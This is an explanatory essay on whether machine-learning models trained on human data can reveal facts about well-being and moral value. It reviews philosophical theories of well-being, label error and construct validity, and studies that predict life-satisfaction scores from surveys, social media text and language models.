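# Can machine learning on human data reveal facts about well-being and moral value?

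## What would it mean to learn a fact about value from data on people?

Machine learning fits a computer model to many examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. A large share of those examples now comes from people's lives. Economists and psychologists fit models to surveys in which people rate their own lives, companies fit them to customers' clicks and purchases, hospitals fit them to patients' records, and AI researchers fit them to people's judgments about whether an act is right or wrong. Many of these models predict well, but it is much less clear whether the patterns they find are evidence about what is good for people and what is morally right, or only about what people say and do.

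Ines, an invented person, watches short videos on her phone every night until about one in the morning. When a survey asks how satisfied she is with her life, on a scale from 0 to 10, she answers 8. Her watch records five and a half hours of broken sleep. These records support different conclusions about how well her life is going.

### Two kinds of value, three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. "Ultimately" excludes things like money, which are good only for what they bring. Well-being, also called prudential value, differs from moral value, which covers what is right, wrong, good or bad from the moral point of view and not only for one person. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive it, but giving may or may not have been good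 for the donor. Similarly, whether late scrolling is bad for Ines is a separate question from whether the company behind the feed does wrong by keeping her up.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what well-being consists in. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted their answers into three families, and most still use his classification.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain, with both words taken broadly. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how something a person never feels could benefit them. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked while they believed the events were real. Most people would not want to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

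Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The thing she wants must actually happen, but she need not feel satisfied. The view owes much of its influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which they thought people's choices could reveal. Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a powerful craving for itself every morning, and is in free and unlimited supply. An addict would fulfill a great many desires, but her life seems no better for it. Desire theorists have replied by counting only some desires, such as those about one's life as a whole, or those a person would still have if fully informed. Critics also say that people want friendship because it is good, so the theory gets the explanation backwards.

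On an objective list theory, certain things, commonly including knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Opponents find this elitist and ask what the things on the list have in common that makes them good for a person.

### Four kinds of data

Researchers give their models four broad kinds of data. Reports are people's descriptions or ratings of their lives and feelings; social scientists call what these ratings capture subjective well-being. Choices range from job changes to single clicks. Outcomes include illness, income, sleep and length of life. Moral verdicts, such as "it's wrong", differ from the other three because they usually concern an act rather than how someone's life is going. Ines could supply all four. When asked, she says it is wrong to design a feed that keeps people awake, though she still uses one.

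Which of these data seem most important depends on one's theory of well-being. A hedonist will want to know how Ines feels from moment to moment. A desire theorist may start from her choices, but will also ask whether she wants to be someone who scrolls until one in the morning. A list theorist who counts health as a good will look at her sleep, whatever she thinks of it. The Happier Lives Institute's guide *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs hedonism with survey measures of momentary feeling, and theories based on desires about one's whole life with ratings of life satisfaction. The two measures mostly give similar results about what is good or bad for people, but they differ on high income, which has a larger effect on satisfaction than on feeling.

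So two kinds of data can disagree about Ines for at least two reasons. One may be a poor measure of what matters, or both may be good measures of different things. Nobody can tell which without some view about what matters.

### What a model learns from its labels

Most of the systems at issue rely on supervised learning, in which the programmer supplies pairs of inputs and labels. The input is a set of features, such as a person's age, income and hours of phone use, and the label is the answer, such as the 8 that Ines gave. In training, the model guesses a label for each input, a scoring rule measures the gap between the guess and the actual label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to shrink it. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, gives the textbook example of pictures labeled "cat" or "non-cat", where the aim is accuracy on pictures outside the training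 set. Researchers check this accuracy with a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest, and see how well it predicts the labels in the part they set aside.

Rothschild argues that language models and game-playing programs depend on the same mechanism and differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the corrective signal. A video feed gets its signal with almost no work, because nobody has to write the labels. Each time Ines watches a video to the end, the company's log gains another example labeled "watched".

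Such a model uses a person's features, *X*, to predict a label, *Y*. If the scoring rule penalises the squared size of each error, the best possible prediction is the average label among people with those features, E[*Y* | *X*]. For a yes-or-no label, under the usual scoring rule, it is the probability of a yes, P(*Y* = yes | *X*). Neither expression contains a term for well-being. A model of survey answers might correctly predict that Ines will say 8, a model of viewing that she will watch another video, and a model of sleep that she will have a bad night. All three can be right because each predicts a different label. Inferring how well she is doing from any of these predictions requires a further assumption that links the label to well-being.

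Part of that assumption concerns error in the labels themselves. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research in which an observed label is a true value plus an error:

*Y* = μ + ε

Their example is a person who really watches three hours of television a day and tells the survey two hours on one occasion and four on another. Slips like these cancel out over many answers. Other errors do not, and Chew and colleagues separate out the error that comes from items nearly everyone finds hard, and the error that comes from lasting habits of the person giving the label. What the model learns then divides in the same way:

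E[*Y* | *X*] = E[μ | *X*] + E[ε | *X*]

If the errors average to zero within every group of people with the same features, the last term disappears and the model tracks the true values. But if people who use their phones at night also tend to round their answers up, the model will learn the rounding along with the satisfaction. More data of the same kind would not help, and a held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the held-out answers contain the same error.

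Even without any error, μ may be the wrong quantity. There is a fact about how many hours of television someone watched, but the true value behind Ines's satisfaction score is presumably her settled opinion of her life. Whether that opinion matches how well her life is going is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users want to measure. For subjective tasks, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) defines the true label as the one that a chosen adjudication procedure would assign, "rather than as an externally verified objective truth". A researcher who wants to reach an objective quantity must also assume that the procedure captures it.

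People also choose labels, often partly for convenience. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn a fuzzy concept into something a model can predict. The data scientists tried to meet four criteria besides validity: simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. When a candidate label proved, for example, too hard to predict, they sometimes swapped it for another. This is sensible engineering, but it should make readers cautious about high accuracy figures, because a team that changes labels until it finds a predictable one will predict that label well whether or not it measures well-being.

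### Evidence, and what it is evidence of

None of this shows that labels carry no information about well-being. Evidence is a much weaker thing than proof. An observation *E* supports a hypothesis *H* if *E* is more likely when *H* is true than when it is false:

P(*E* | *H*) > P(*E* | not-*H*)

The ratio of these two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, is a common measure of how strong the support is. Multiplying the prior odds of *H* by it gives the new odds. Evidence can support a hypothesis and still leave it improbable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation illustrates with a positive test for a rare disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a thousand has the disease, and that the test is positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is 18, which is fairly strong support, but a person who tests positive still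 has less than a 2% chance of being ill. Almost anything that goes along with a good life is therefore evidence about well-being, but it is harder to determine how much that evidence should change anyone's beliefs.

Under this definition, if an observation supports a hypothesis, its absence must count against that hypothesis. A company that treats long viewing times as a sign that its feed is good for people must therefore treat a fall in viewing as a sign that it is not. It cannot explain the fall by saying that contented users got what they came for. A single observation can also support several rival hypotheses. Ines's scrolling supports both the hypothesis that she enjoys it and the hypothesis that she cannot stop, since either would make the scrolling more likely than indifference would.

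Evidence of well-being is different from what well-being consists in. A high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but cooling the thermometer doesn't make the patient less ill. For a hedonist, Ines's answer of 8 is likewise evidence, perhaps good evidence, of how much pleasure her life contains. Some philosophers think instead that well-being consists in being satisfied with one's life. On their view, Ines's favourable judgement of her life is what makes it go well, though the number she ticks is still only evidence of that judgement. The role of poor sleep also depends on the theory. To a hedonist it matters because it makes people miserable, while to someone who counts health as part of well-being it is bad in itself.

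The difference matters when someone tries to improve the figures. If well-being consists in satisfaction, making Ines more satisfied makes her life better by definition. But if her score is only evidence of well-being, it could rise because the survey went out on a sunny Friday, even if nothing about her life had changed.

### Three claims

Someone who says that data can teach people about value might mean any of three things, which differ a good deal in strength.

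Descriptive claim: data on people reveal what people say, choose and judge.

Causal claim: data on people reveal what brings about the things that people already agree are good, such as health or freedom from pain.

Normative claim: data on people reveal what is good or right.

The descriptive claim is the one a held-out test checks directly. There is little reason to doubt it in general, though how well it holds for a given model has to be tested. The claim is also not trivial, since a model may well predict Ines's bedtime better than she can.

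Showing that long commutes lower well-being takes more than prediction. Surveys link the two, but a model could use commuting time to predict satisfaction even if commuting did no harm, for example because gloomy people tend to live further from work. The causal claim also needs a standard of well-being. The philosopher of science Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such claims "mixed claims", meaning empirical claims about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Well-being" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A scientist may make the value judgement without noticing, by using the satisfaction survey her field has always used and thereby accepting its founders' view that satisfaction is what counts.

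Alexandrova thinks that mixed claims belong in science and that scientists lose something if they restate them as conditionals, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it". Peters replies that nothing is lost. The conditional makes the value judgement explicit, but Ines can't use it as advice until somebody decides whether the "if" part is true. On either view, researchers choose a standard of well-being before they analyse the data.

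In practice this may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. The Happier Lives Institute observes that the rival theories often converge, and that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on any plausible theory. One of Alexandrova's proposed rules for mixed claims is to check whether their value presuppositions hold up across such disagreements. The claim that lost sleep is bad for Ines seems to pass, since losing sleep plausibly makes her feel worse, gets in the way of things she wants to do and damages her health. But whether the videos are worth the lost sleep depends on how much the enjoyment counts, and the theories disagree about that.

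The normative claim is the contested one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being, every theory of well-being rests ultimately on reflective judgement, even if it also draws on empirical evidence, and many philosophers hold more generally that facts about what is the case never entail conclusions about what ought to be. But facts can be evidence for a conclusion without entailing it. By the definition above, people's verdicts support the hypothesis that something is good if people are more likely to call it good when it is good than when it is not. If they would give the same verdicts either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the verdicts provide no evidence, however many are collected.

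The ratio could differ from 1 if the people judging have some experience of what they judge. John Stuart Mill thought that the way to compare two pleasures was to ask people who had experienced both. Ines has tried late nights, and she tried early ones before she had the phone, so her considered preference between them might be some evidence about which is better for her. Philosophers use a contrasting case against simple desire theories. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he chooses to stay, with no idea what the other lives are like. He would probably have made the same choice whether or not he would have been better off outside, so his choice is very weak evidence about what is good for him, even though a model with data on enough such monks could predict it almost perfectly.

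## How well can machines predict how satisfied people say they are?

Models that predict real people's satisfaction scores are much less accurate than the imaginary model of the monks, which was right almost every time. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested several such models on surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2010 and 2018. Even with hundreds of facts about each person, the best models accounted for only about 30% of the variation in their satisfaction scores.

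The three surveys asked slightly different questions. Germans rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and Britons from 1 to 7. Americans pictured a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and chose the step they stood on.

### Four methods and two lists of variables

Social scientists usually predict such answers with linear regression. Each fact about a person gets a weight, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

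*ŝ* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The method picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The result is easy to interpret, but unless the researcher builds in an exception, losing a job lowers everyone's predicted satisfaction by the same number of points, whether they are 25 or 60.

Oparina and colleagues compared linear regression with three alternatives. LASSO is a linear regression that also penalises large weights. It minimises

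Σ(*s* − *ŝ*)² + λ Σ|*b*|

where *s* is the actual answer and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Variables that contribute little end up with a weight of exactly zero, which is useful when a survey has hundreds of them.

Random forests and gradient boosting both rely on regression trees. A tree splits people into two groups, using whichever question and cut-off leave the smallest squared errors, then splits each group again, and so on. Its prediction for Ines is the average answer in the group where she ends up. A tree can therefore discover for itself that losing a job hurts more at some ages than at others, but a single large tree also fits the quirks of its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging many trees (a thousand, in this study), each grown on a different random resample of the people and with a random subset of the variables available at each split. Gradient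 boosting grows small trees one after another and trains each new one on the errors that remain:

new prediction = old prediction + η × predicted error

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps each correction small.

The researchers trained every method on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%. They tried two lists of variables. The short list contained the variables that studies in this field normally use, such as age, income, marital status, employment and general health. The full list contained nearly every variable in each survey, 67 in the US and about 450 in each of the other two countries. The table gives the R-squared on the held-out people for linear regression and for gradient boosting, which did best throughout.

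| | Short list, linear regression | Short list, gradient boosting | Full list, linear regression | Full list, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.318 |
| United Kingdom | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.215 | 0.243 |
| United States | 0.122 | 0.140 | 0.270 | 0.280 |

Gradient boosting predicts life satisfaction modestly better than linear regression. Removing all health information from the short-list regression lowered its R-squared by about 0.03. The gain from switching to gradient boosting is about as large as that loss in Germany, but only 15% as large in the UK. Asking more questions helps far more, since the full list roughly doubles the R-squared even for linear regression. Random forests did worse than linear regression on the full list in both Germany and the US.

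Smaller, more recent studies also suggest that flexible methods predict little or no better than linear regression. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* (2026), linear regression predicted life satisfaction best of six algorithms, with an R-squared of 0.129. In *Predicting Psychological Flourishing Among Psychologists* (2026), a random forest reached 0.282 and linear regression 0.273. Oparina, Tkatchenko and colleagues suggest one reason in *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the three-country study. Most survey questions have yes-or-no answers or a few categories, and a yes-or-no variable can't have a curved effect. A flexible method can then improve on a straight line only by finding variables whose effects depend on each other.

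### How much is there to predict?

No model could reach an R-squared of 1, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Someone may say 7 on a bad day and 8 on a good one, even if her view of her life hasn't changed. Oparina and colleagues take their estimate of this noise from an earlier study, in which people's answers on two occasions had a correlation of 0.59.

The measurement model from the previous section explains why that number works as a ceiling. Two answers from the same person, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, share μ, her settled opinion of her life, and differ only in their errors. If the errors are equally large on average and unrelated to μ or to each other, the correlation between the answers is

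corr(*Y*₁, *Y*₂) = Var(μ) / Var(*Y*)

That ratio is also the highest R-squared a model can reach, because even a model that predicted everyone's μ exactly could not predict the noise. If the ratio is 0.59, an R-squared of 0.30 is about half the maximum.

The calculation assumes that people's lives didn't change between the two occasions. If some really did, 0.59 is too low. It also assumes that people have no lasting habits in how they use the scale. If some people habitually avoid the ends of the scale, they do so both times, so the formula counts their habit as part of μ and 0.59 is too high.

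An R-squared of 0.30 also leaves large errors in predictions for individuals. The typical error is √(1 − 0.30), or about 0.84, times what it would be if we guessed the average for everybody. Using several hundred facts about Ines to guess her answer would therefore reduce the typical error by about 16%.

Caspar Kaiser, one of the study's lead authors, finds the unexplained variation the most exciting part. The Oxford Wellbeing Research Centre's announcement of the study, *Machine learning a better predictor of human wellbeing than existing models* (2025), quotes him calling it wellbeing "dark matter" that researchers will probably find only by going beyond traditional surveys. This seems a little too hopeful. The models miss 70% of the variation, and the retest figure implies that 41 points of that are noise, which no new data about people's lives would explain. The other 29 or so points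 are still worth trying to explain.

The ceiling of 0.30 applies only to particular lists of questions, and models given other lists can exceed it. Khreich and Ayoub (2026), in *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters*, used 77 variables from the European Values Study to predict the answers of 23,568 parents aged 45 or over whose children had left home. Their held-out R-squared was 0.362 for life satisfaction and 0.244 for happiness. The variable with the largest weight for life satisfaction was how much freedom and control people felt they had over their lives, ahead of their health. That question already asks people to judge their lives, so they may give a low answer simply because they are unhappy with how things are going. A model can predict an answer better when it can use questions similar to the one it is predicting.

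Some published figures look much higher than any of these. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.8% accuracy on a Danish survey of about 19,000 people. But the model only sorted people into "content" and "discontent", and nearly all Danes in the sample were content. Another model in the paper had an accuracy of 94.1% but a macro F1 score of only 48.5%. An F1 score combines how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group, and the macro version averages the score over both groups. If 94.1% of people are content, calling everyone content gives an F1 of 97% for the content group and 0 for the discontented one, which averages to 48.5%. The second model's scores are therefore what one would expect if it found no discontented people, and its accuracy was slightly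 above the headline figure.

Khan and colleagues' best models identify some of the dissatisfied people, with a macro F1 of about 73%. But prediction was easier because the 27 questions the researchers kept include whether a person is depressed and how content they are with their job.

### Which answers the models rely on

A thousand trees are much harder to interpret than a linear regression, whose weights anyone can inspect. Oparina and colleagues therefore used permutation importance, which works for any kind of model. They randomly shuffled the values of one variable, such as income, among the held-out people, so that Ines might get a dentist's income, and left everything else about each person the same. They then ran the trained model again and measured how far its R-squared fell. The importance of income is the average fall over ten such shuffles, which is small if the model makes little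 use of income.

Health and personal relationships ranked near the top in all three countries. People whose health limited their activities were less satisfied on average, and people with fulfilling relationships were more satisfied. Personality also mattered in Germany and the UK, where the surveys measured it. Worrying a lot and feeling relaxed were among the three most important variables in the UK, and worrying and patience were among the top four in Germany. Linear regression and the tree methods largely agreed, with correlations between their rankings of 0.58 or higher. The researchers conclude that machine learning validates the earlier, human-guided search for what matters. The agreement suggests that the rankings don't depend heavily on the statistical method, but every method predicted the same answers from the same survey questions, so a fault in the answers or the questions would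 affect them all.

A variable's importance depends on which other variables are in the list. On the full lists, household income and being able to pay for healthcare were important in the US, while money hardly featured in Germany or the UK. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers used the short list, which is similar in all three countries, so it is not good evidence that Americans care more about money. A long survey may contain a dozen questions that reflect how well off someone is, and shuffling the answers to one of them barely reduces the model's accuracy if it can use the others. A low importance score can therefore mean either that a variable is irrelevant or that other variables carry the same information.

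### An algorithm with no axe to grind

Researchers have argued for years about whether satisfaction dips in middle age and whether extra income stops making a difference above some level. Oparina and colleagues point out that the answers depend partly on researchers' prior beliefs and how they set up their models. They write that algorithms could be used to assess these questions impartially because they "have no 'axe to grind'".

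Tree-based models can reveal curves that a standard regression would miss. Economists often put age and age squared into a linear regression, which can only produce a smooth, symmetrical curve, whatever the data look like. In Germany, the UK and the US, the tree-based models still showed satisfaction falling towards middle age and rising again until about 70, but with a sharp rise around 65, which the researchers suspect reflects retirement. In the US, predicted satisfaction also dropped steeply after 90. For income, the predictions fit the usual assumption that each doubling adds about the same amount of satisfaction over much of the range. Predicted satisfaction stopped rising above roughly 50,000 euros a year in Germany and 40,000 pounds in the UK, after an adjustment for household size. The researchers found no such plateau in the US, but the American survey put everyone earning over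 100,000 dollars into one band and had no data on household size that year.

But researchers had to make several decisions before they used the algorithm, including what to predict. The 2022 version of the study also reports models of people's recent feelings. In the American data, these models had an R-squared of 0.42 to 0.46 for negative feelings, such as worry and anger, and 0.26 to 0.30 for positive ones. Income was no longer among the most important variables for either. So whether money is among the things that matter most depends on whether researchers ask people to judge their lives or to report their feelings.

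The researchers also removed measures of mental health from the full lists, along with direct measures of subjective well-being, such as happiness, satisfaction with particular areas of life and people's own ratings of their health. This was reasonable, since we learn little about what makes people satisfied from a model that uses happiness to predict life satisfaction. However, it is hard to decide what to exclude. They kept questions about how much a person worries, as a personality trait, even though this clearly overlaps with mental health. The ranking would probably have looked quite different if they had included mental health.

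Such decisions also affect the income curve, which shows predicted satisfaction at each level of income while holding constant the other variables on the short list, including health and home ownership. If money improves people's lives partly by letting them buy a house, the curve leaves out that benefit. Trees can also produce a plateau even if satisfaction keeps rising with income, because a tree gives the same prediction to everyone above its highest income cut-off, and with few rich people in the data that cut-off may be fairly low. The plateau may still be real, but the curve is weaker evidence for it than a result that didn't depend on such choices.

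In its announcement, the Wellbeing Research Centre contrasts the new approach with older studies, in which a human picks the variables and may introduce bias. But humans also wrote the 450 questions. Khreich and Ayoub are more careful, saying that their method reduces selective attention in choosing predictors, which is one kind of discretion, within a "pre-existing, theory-shaped measurement space".

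### Why a good predictor need not be a cause

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people are lonely. Lonely people rate their lives at 5, and people who aren't lonely rate theirs at 8. Of the lonely, 80% scroll on their phones late at night, and of the others 20% do. Suppose also that scrolling has no effect on satisfaction. Late scrollers will have an average score of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, and people who don't scroll late will average 7.4. A model trained on data about phone use but not loneliness will correctly predict a score 1.8 points lower for late scrollers, and phone use will have a high permutation importance. But stopping people from scrolling late at night would not raise average satisfaction.

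Statisticians mark the difference with a special notation. The model estimates

E[*s* | scrolls late]

which is the average answer among people who happen to scroll late. Someone who is thinking of changing people's habits needs to know

E[*s* | do(scrolls late)]

which is the average answer if something made everyone scroll late. In the example, the first quantity is 5.6 and the second is 6.5, the average of the whole population. Held-out tests check only the first.

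Adding loneliness to the list of variables would solve the problem here, which is one advantage of lists with hundreds of variables. But the list has to contain the right variables and the survey has to measure them well, and researchers cannot tell from the R-squared whether both conditions hold. Dissatisfaction may also affect the other variables, by leading people to neglect their friendships or judge their health more harshly. A tendency to worry could lower a person's satisfaction, or just make her give gloomier answers to every question.

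Oparina and colleagues also report figures that could easily be mistaken for causal effects. To find whether a variable raises or lowers predicted satisfaction, they set it to a low value for everybody, then to a high value, and compared the model's predictions. Although this resembles an experiment, it changes only the model's input, and in the example above it would give the same misleading 1.8 points. They state that their analysis is correlational and name the search for causes as a next step.

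One of their additional tests comes somewhat closer to showing what affects satisfaction. The German and UK surveys question the same people every year, so the researchers could separate a person's average on each variable from the yearly changes around that average. In the 2022 version, nearly all of the most important variables were the averages. The main exception was whether health limited a person's activities, for which the yearly changes mattered too. So the models mostly capture differences between people, and are much less informative about what happens when someone's circumstances change. The exception makes it more plausible that health affects satisfaction, because things that stay constant about a person can't explain why her answer changes.

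The opposite mistake is also possible, since something can matter a great deal and predict nothing. Almost everyone in Germany has clean drinking water, so shuffling that variable among Germans would change hardly anybody's data. Its measured importance would be close to zero, although losing clean water would be a disaster.

### Reading satisfaction from what people write

Surveys are slow and expensive, so many researchers have hoped to estimate people's satisfaction from what they already write. Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of doing this in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*. They collected over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015, grouped them by US county, and compared the results for 1,208 counties with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey.

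The simpler way is to count words. A widely used dictionary, LIWC, lists words that are supposed to express positive emotion, and a county's score is the share of its words that are on the list. Another list, LabMT, rates about 10,000 common words for happiness. Counties that scored higher on either list were less satisfied with life, with correlations of −0.21 for LIWC and −0.27 for LabMT.

Three very common words, "lol", "love" and "good", caused much of the trouble. They made up about a quarter of all the positive words that LIWC counted, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. "Lol" can mark irony, flirting or sympathy as easily as joy. When the researchers removed these three words, the correlation between LIWC scores and happiness went from −0.13 to +0.13.

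The alternative is to let a model learn from the survey which words go with satisfaction, regardless of what they seem to mean. The researchers' own models of this kind, trained on county tweets and Gallup answers, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the survey results. (Squaring these gives 0.26 to 0.41, which is roughly comparable to an R-squared.) Such a model may treat "taxes" and "mortgages" as signs of high well-being, because people who write about them tend to own homes and have decent incomes. These words can help predict a county's well-being even though there is no reason to think that tweeting about mortgages makes people happier.

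The trained models' predictions partly reflected how prosperous a county was. County satisfaction correlated at 0.59 with an index of income and education, and most links between language and well-being shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for both. Some trained models still predicted happiness slightly better than income and education did. County figures also make the method look better, because averaging over hundreds of respondents cancels out most of the noise in individual answers. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, the trained models' correlations were below 0.25.

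For *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected the Facebook posts of 2,644 American adults with full-time jobs and asked them how happy, meaningful and psychologically rich (full of varied and interesting experiences) their lives had been. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.230 for a model that used only the posts and 0.231 for one that used only age, gender, income and education. For meaning, the correlations were 0.274 and 0.255, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the posts to the demographic facts clearly improved predictions only for psychological richness, where the correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.210.

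Years of someone's posts predicted her satisfaction about as well as four boxes on a form. Bonner and colleagues used fairly old techniques, counting words in categories and topics, and a current language model might get more out of the same posts. But people choose what to post, and much of what affects their satisfaction may never appear there.

The results are very different when researchers ask people to write about their satisfaction. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 Americans "Overall in your life, are you satisfied or not?" and had them answer with ten words and with a longer text. The participants did the same for harmony in life, then filled in the usual numbered scales. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turned each answer into a long list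 of numbers based on the words and their context, and the researchers trained a regression to predict the scale scores from those numbers. The predicted scores had a correlation with the actual scores of 0.80 for satisfaction and 0.85 for harmony.

A correlation of 0.80 is equivalent to an R-squared of 0.64, about twice what Oparina and colleagues got from 450 variables. But the tasks are hardly comparable, because Kjell and colleagues had people answer almost the same question twice, in words and then in numbers, and the model predicted the numbers from the words. This is useful because words can reveal what a person had in mind when she judged her life, which a numerical rating can't. It does not show that a computer can work out how satisfied someone is from other facts about her.

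The authors describe these correlations as close to the theoretical limit. For harmony, the correlation of 0.85 was higher than the 0.71 to 0.77 found when people fill in the same scale twice. One likely explanation is that participants wrote their texts and filled in the scales in a single sitting, so a passing good mood would affect both and strengthen the correlation. In a retest weeks later, that mood may have passed, which would weaken the correlation between the two sets of answers.

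### Asking a language model about 64 countries

A large language model can guess how satisfied a person is from a description of her, without first being trained on survey answers. This would be most valuable in poor countries, where good surveys are scarce. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested the idea on 64,000 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey, a thousand from each of 64 countries. They gave four models each person's age, education, income level, health, country and many other details, and asked for a score from 0 to 10 for how satisfied the person was.

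The language models missed the actual answer by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while a linear regression missed by 1.37. The regression had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to 80% of the data and gave the language models no examples of the task. The language models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also small or mid-sized, and far stronger ones now exist. Their average error is therefore weak evidence of what is possible today, and is less informative than where the errors fell.

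All of the methods, including the regressions, did worst on people who were very dissatisfied, but the problem was worst for the language models. Three of the four language models predicted a strong benefit from education, although in the survey education made little difference after accounting for income and other circumstances. All four overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health, and underestimated how much people's satisfaction depended on income and on feeling free to run their own lives.

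Differences between countries almost vanished in the models' predictions. After adjusting for people's individual circumstances, the actual country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American one to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point either way. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians reported being more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, and Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans less satisfied. The models missed most of this even though the prompts named the country. A 7 may not mean the same thing in Mexico as in Ethiopia, but that is a separate problem, because the models only had to predict the number.

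For most of the models, errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less human development and fewer internet users. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training data, since language models learn mainly from text written by people in rich, well-connected countries. That is plausible, particularly because the models predicted that satisfaction rises with income at nearly the same rate everywhere, when it actually rises much faster in less developed countries. But the pattern may have a second cause. If every method predicts poorly for very dissatisfied people, countries with many such people will show larger errors even if the training data represent those countries well.

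The researchers also tested how the models reason about unfamiliar facts. They wrote fake research papers reporting that one absurd habit, such as listening to unicorn voices, raises life satisfaction and that another, such as having a dinosaur companion, lowers it. With these papers in the prompt, they asked the models about people with habits that lay in between and that no paper had mentioned, such as keeping a dragon as a pet. In three of the four models, predicted satisfaction fell gradually as the habits became less like the first and more like the second, and the pattern reversed when the researchers swapped the findings. Claude's predictions barely changed. The researchers conclude that the models rely on similarity of wording rather than understanding. However, a sensible person who believed that dinosaurs make people miserable might also have doubts about dragons, so the experiment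 does not really distinguish understanding from reliance on similar wording.

In a final test, the researchers told Claude that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is typically lower than in most other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe moved closer to the survey results but stayed too high. Its predictions for other regions shifted as well. The researchers knew to make this correction only because they already had survey answers from those four countries.

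## Is predicting a satisfaction score the same as measuring well-being?

In all of these studies, a prediction counted as right if it matched the person's survey answer. If a model predicted 6 and the person had ticked 8, the model was off by two points, whether or not 8 was a good description of how her life was going. Psychologists use a procedure called construct validation to check whether a questionnaire measures the intended construct, such as life satisfaction or anxiety.

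### How psychologists validate a questionnaire

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) describe three stages of construct validation. Researchers first define the construct, drawing on anything from philosophy to the dictionary. They then choose the questions and a way of scoring the answers. Finally, they test the questionnaire on people, which is supposed to make the result scientific.

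The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, consists of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People say how strongly they agree with each. To test it, the psychologists used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of latent variables that could account for the way answers go together. With one latent variable *F*, the model of a person's answer to statement *j* is

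*x*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*F* + *e*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ is how strongly the answer depends on *F* and *e*ⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that answer. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variation, which suggests that the five statements mostly measure the same thing. It doesn't tell us what that thing is. It could be satisfaction, but a general habit of agreeing with statements would also make the answers go together.

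Researchers therefore compare the scores with other information. People who score high on a well-being scale should tend to have better health and fewer symptoms of depression, and their scores should have little to do with unrelated things, such as eyesight. Some early evidence for Diener's scale came from 53 elderly people in Illinois. Their scores had a correlation of 0.43 with ratings from a long interview about how active they were and how far they directed their own learning. Alexandrova and Haybron call this adequate by the standards of the field. It is not very impressive, because one measure accounts for only 18% of the variation in the other, and an active person need not be satisfied. But researchers have since added much more evidence, including ratings by people who know the respondents well.

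Nobody can observe satisfaction directly and compare it with the score. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature. They began with crude thermometers and vague ideas about heat, and used each to correct the other. Alexandrova and Haybron think this is a defensible way to measure well-being too, provided researchers consider all the evidence.

### Too many plausible correlations

Well-being is a normative category, since to say that someone has more of it is to say that her life is going better for her. Yet Alexandrova and Haybron argue that, in practice, psychologists test their measures of well-being almost entirely with statistics. They call this practice "theory avoidant".

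As a result, the tests are too easy to pass. In this field nearly everything correlates with nearly everything else, and common sense supports both the view that money buys happiness and the view that it doesn't. Imagine two questionnaires whose scores both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but one suggests that money matters more than relationships and the other the reverse. Psychologists could find both patterns plausible and declare both questionnaires valid, though at most one has the order right.

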